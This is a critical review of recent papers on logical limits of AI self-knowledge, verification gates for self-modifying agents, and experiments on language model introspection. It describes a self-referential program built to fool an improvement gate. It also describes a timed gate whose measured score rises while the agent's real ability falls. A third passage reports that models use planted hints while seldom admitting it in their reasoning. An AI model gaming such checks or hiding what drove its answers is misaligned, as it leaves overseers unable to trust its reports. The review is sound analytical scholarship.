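Buono (2026) claims in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* that every consistent and sufficiently expressive "finite syntactic system" has a theorem about its own limits that it cannot produce. Such a system has finitely many symbols, rewriting rules and starting expressions. One example has two rules for addition, 0 + x → x and s(x) + y → s(x + y), where s means "successor". Neither rule applies to a + b if a and b are new constants, so the system cannot turn a + b into b + a. The example is correct, but the limit comes from these particular rules, since adding induction removes it, as it does the same gap in Q.

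The general theorem has more serious problems. Buono assumes that a program can decide whether a sentence is derivable, because it can list all the derivations. But a list only ever confirms that a sentence is derivable, never that it is not. For a consistent system as strong as Q, the assumption leads to a contradiction. The system could then prove every true statement of the form "φ is derivable" or "φ is not derivable". Let G be equivalent to "G is not derivable":

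- If G is derivable, the system proves that it is, and so refutes G.
- If G is not derivable, the system proves that it is not, and so proves G.

Taken literally, the theorem therefore covers no system of this strength. With the usual definition of derivability, only Gödel's first incompleteness theorem remains, in Rosser's stronger form.

Buono also states a version without the expressiveness condition. He argues that a finite system cannot represent itself because this would take infinitely many levels. Q is a counterexample because it has finitely many axioms and a formula for its own provability. Buono uses this faulty argument to conclude that an AI system can state its fundamental limits only if someone has told it about them, and that no finite system is conscious "in the full sense".

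In an appendix, Buono treats a language model as a table that gives the likeliest next word for every text that fits in the context window. Buono concedes that such a model may contradict itself across prompts and is probably not expressive enough. It cannot be expressive enough, because a finite table produces only finitely many texts and Q has infinitely many theorems. Buono then adds a proof checker to make up for this, but the undecidable sentence now comes from the checker's theory, so we learn nothing new about the model.

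### Larger models and undecided sentences

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) considers a series of growing systems in which no system loses an ability that an earlier one had. Let U(n) be the probability that system n solves a task drawn at random from a fixed distribution. U(n) never falls and never exceeds 1, so it approaches a limit, and the gain from each system to the next approaches 0.

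The proof is correct but uses no logic, and would work for any score with a maximum. It also doesn't show when the gains become small. U could stay at 0.1 for a million systems and then jump to 0.9. For prediction tasks, Majumdar gives a bound on each gain, but the bound depends on the lengths of the shortest descriptions of all possible hypotheses, which no program can compute in general.

The logical part represents the reasoning of system n by a consistent theory Tₙ that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. By Rosser's theorem, Tₙ leaves some sentence ρₙ undecided. Majumdar concludes that system n cannot solve the task of deciding ρₙ. This does not follow from Majumdar's assumption that the system solves whatever Tₙ decides. It would follow if the system could solve only what Tₙ decides, but a system with other ways of finding answers might get ρₙ right.

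No sentence has to stay undecided in every theory. Suppose each theory in a series adds to the previous one the next true sentence from a list of all arithmetical sentences. Every theory leaves some sentences undecided, though later theories decide each of them. No program could build the whole series, but Majumdar's conditions apply only to each theory separately.

### No general test for improvement

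*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a more careful result about agents that propose changes to themselves. An automatic gate V compares the current program p with a proposed replacement q, and always either accepts or rejects q. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. The gate should accept q exactly when q scores higher than p.

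Suppose that p scores 0. Using the technique that lets a program refer to its own text, one can write a program q that does the following:

1. Run V on p and q.
2. If V accepts, output 0. If V rejects, output 1.

V accepts q exactly when q is not an improvement, so V is wrong about q whatever it decides. Letting the gate choose randomly does not help if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair. Moser and colleagues have also formalised the main theorems in Lean.

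The theorem rules out a general procedure, but it does not show that anyone will find q hard to verify. Someone who knows V can run it once on p and q, see the answer, and work out what q does. Showing that a particular system cannot be verified also requires specifying the theory in which the verification takes place. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and outputs 1 if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the program scores 0, but PA cannot prove this, while a stronger theory can.

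Another option is a gate that doesn't have to accept every improvement. If it accepts only replacements with a checked proof of improvement, and the proof system is sound, it never accepts a bad one. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

Most real gates set a time limit and test a limited number of candidates, so they can run every candidate. The program q then no longer works as a counterexample, because it would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than the time limit for a single candidate. But a time limit creates a different problem. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, all too slowly to count. Each update makes one solution fast enough but leaves the agent unable to solve another task. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser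 and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with a longer limit. The time-limit problem seems the more useful warning for present systems, since it involves neither self-reference nor an adversary.

### Checking how one has understood the rules

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks whether a system can check its own interpretation of the rules it must follow. In one example, an assistant has to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy, and each term has two readings:

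- "Helpful" means doing what users ask, or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means not stating falsehoods, or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means not sharing data, or not recording conversations.

Doing what users ask requires recording conversations, and correcting misconceptions requires serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

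Young proves that deciding whether any combination satisfies all the constraints is *NP-complete*. A program can quickly check a proposed combination, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. The proof translates a standard problem about truth values into one about readings of words. A long enough search always gives the answer, so the limit concerns only time.

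The definition is weaker than the usual meaning of "verification", because finding one of the five consistent combinations does not show that the assistant has adopted the one its designers intended. Young therefore also defines the problem of deciding whether all consistent readings agree on the safety-critical terms, and conjectures that this second problem is harder.

Young further argues that an assistant that answers complex questions quickly cannot have checked its rules completely, but this does not follow. NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with the number of terms, and three terms need only eight checks. If the rules are the same for every user, the designer can also run the checks before anyone asks a question. Young also suggests that prompts that get round a model's rules are "an analogous empirical manifestation" of the theorem, but this is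 an analogy that the theorem does not prove.

### What language models report about themselves

The theorems do not settle whether a language model describes its own limits correctly, so researchers have to test it. A model may infer a correct description from texts about similar models, so many experiments look for *privileged access*, the ability of a model to describe itself better than another model with the same evidence can.

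Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that a model trained this way predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a different model trained on records of that behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests by Laine and colleagues, in which models including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 predicted their own outputs fairly well. But when two rules fitted a situation equally well, all the models tested were barely better than chance at predicting which they would follow. Much stronger models have since replaced those models.

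*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes, then asked them in a separate conversation how heavily they weighed each one. The reports correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models did not rely on common sense or on rereading their choices. They may still have recalled a fact about themselves stored during training, without observing how they decided. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) finds that accurate self-reports appear much later in training than good decisions, and then improve suddenly.

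Another experiment concerns *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), four models judged whether sentences came from a low setting (0.5 or below) or a high one (1.5 or above). Some sentences were their own and some came from the other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the models did no better on their own sentences. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a model can be right without privileged access because it generally reports a low temperature if the prompt asks for a "factual" sentence.

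A test of 21 models on grammar also found no privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's stated judgements about sentences matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

The results on saying "I don't know" are somewhat better. Ferrando and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found internal features that distinguish people and things a model can recall facts about from those it can't. Changing these features changed how often the model gave made-up answers. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that models' confidence can match their accuracy well, though that confidence may depend on superficial patterns in the question. A robot's designer could therefore treat "I don't know where the striped block is" as evidence that the robot lacks this information, after checking how often such statements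 are right.

A model's reports about its current reply seem less reliable. When experimenters planted hints in a prompt, models used them but mentioned doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. In another experiment, Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's computation and asked whether it noticed anything. When the concept was text in capitals, the model could report an "overly intense, high-volume concept". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* cautions that, in a related experiment, adding a pattern can make a model more likely to name the concept even if it has noticed nothing.

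Zhang and colleagues cite a preliminary study by Bae (2026) in which questions like the liar sentence led to more contradictory answers. They rightly do not treat this as confirming a theorem. A model that contradicts itself about the liar sentence may just be reasoning badly, and Tarski's theorem does not predict what any particular program will write.

### Whether self-improvement needs a self-model

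Zhang and colleagues argue that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it has a faithful model of how it works. They start from John von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine, which contains a description of the whole machine. They then construct a program that reads its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified text.

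They prove that if a self-contained program can deliberately change any part of itself, it must contain a description of itself and a means of executing that description. This result is weaker than their main claim, which they call a conjecture. A program can have a perfect copy of its own code and still be bad at predicting what a change will do. Being able to change everything also does not guarantee improvement. One of their lemmas, for example, uses a procedure that reaches every program of a certain form by going through the possible texts in order and accepting each one.

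As evidence, Zhang and colleagues point out that when a model criticises and revises its own answers, it usually stops improving after a few rounds. Poor self-knowledge could explain this, but they acknowledge that repeated training on a model's own output could too, because it can reduce the variety of the model's data. That would affect even a system with a perfect self-model.

They list four abilities to test in a system: modelling its own processing, using that model to predict its behaviour, comparing the predictions with what happens, and changing itself to reduce the errors. They leave open whether self-improvement would increase suddenly or gradually as the self-model became more accurate.

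A direct test would vary the accuracy of the self-model while keeping the starting abilities, data and computing time the same. Before each change, the system would predict which tasks it would pass after it, and the experimenters would record the results without showing them to the system. If the conjecture is right, systems that predict accurately should keep improving for more rounds. If another model could predict an improving system's behaviour equally well, that would not refute the conjecture, because a self-model can be accurate without being privileged. A system that kept improving while its predictions were no better than chance would be strong evidence against the conjecture.
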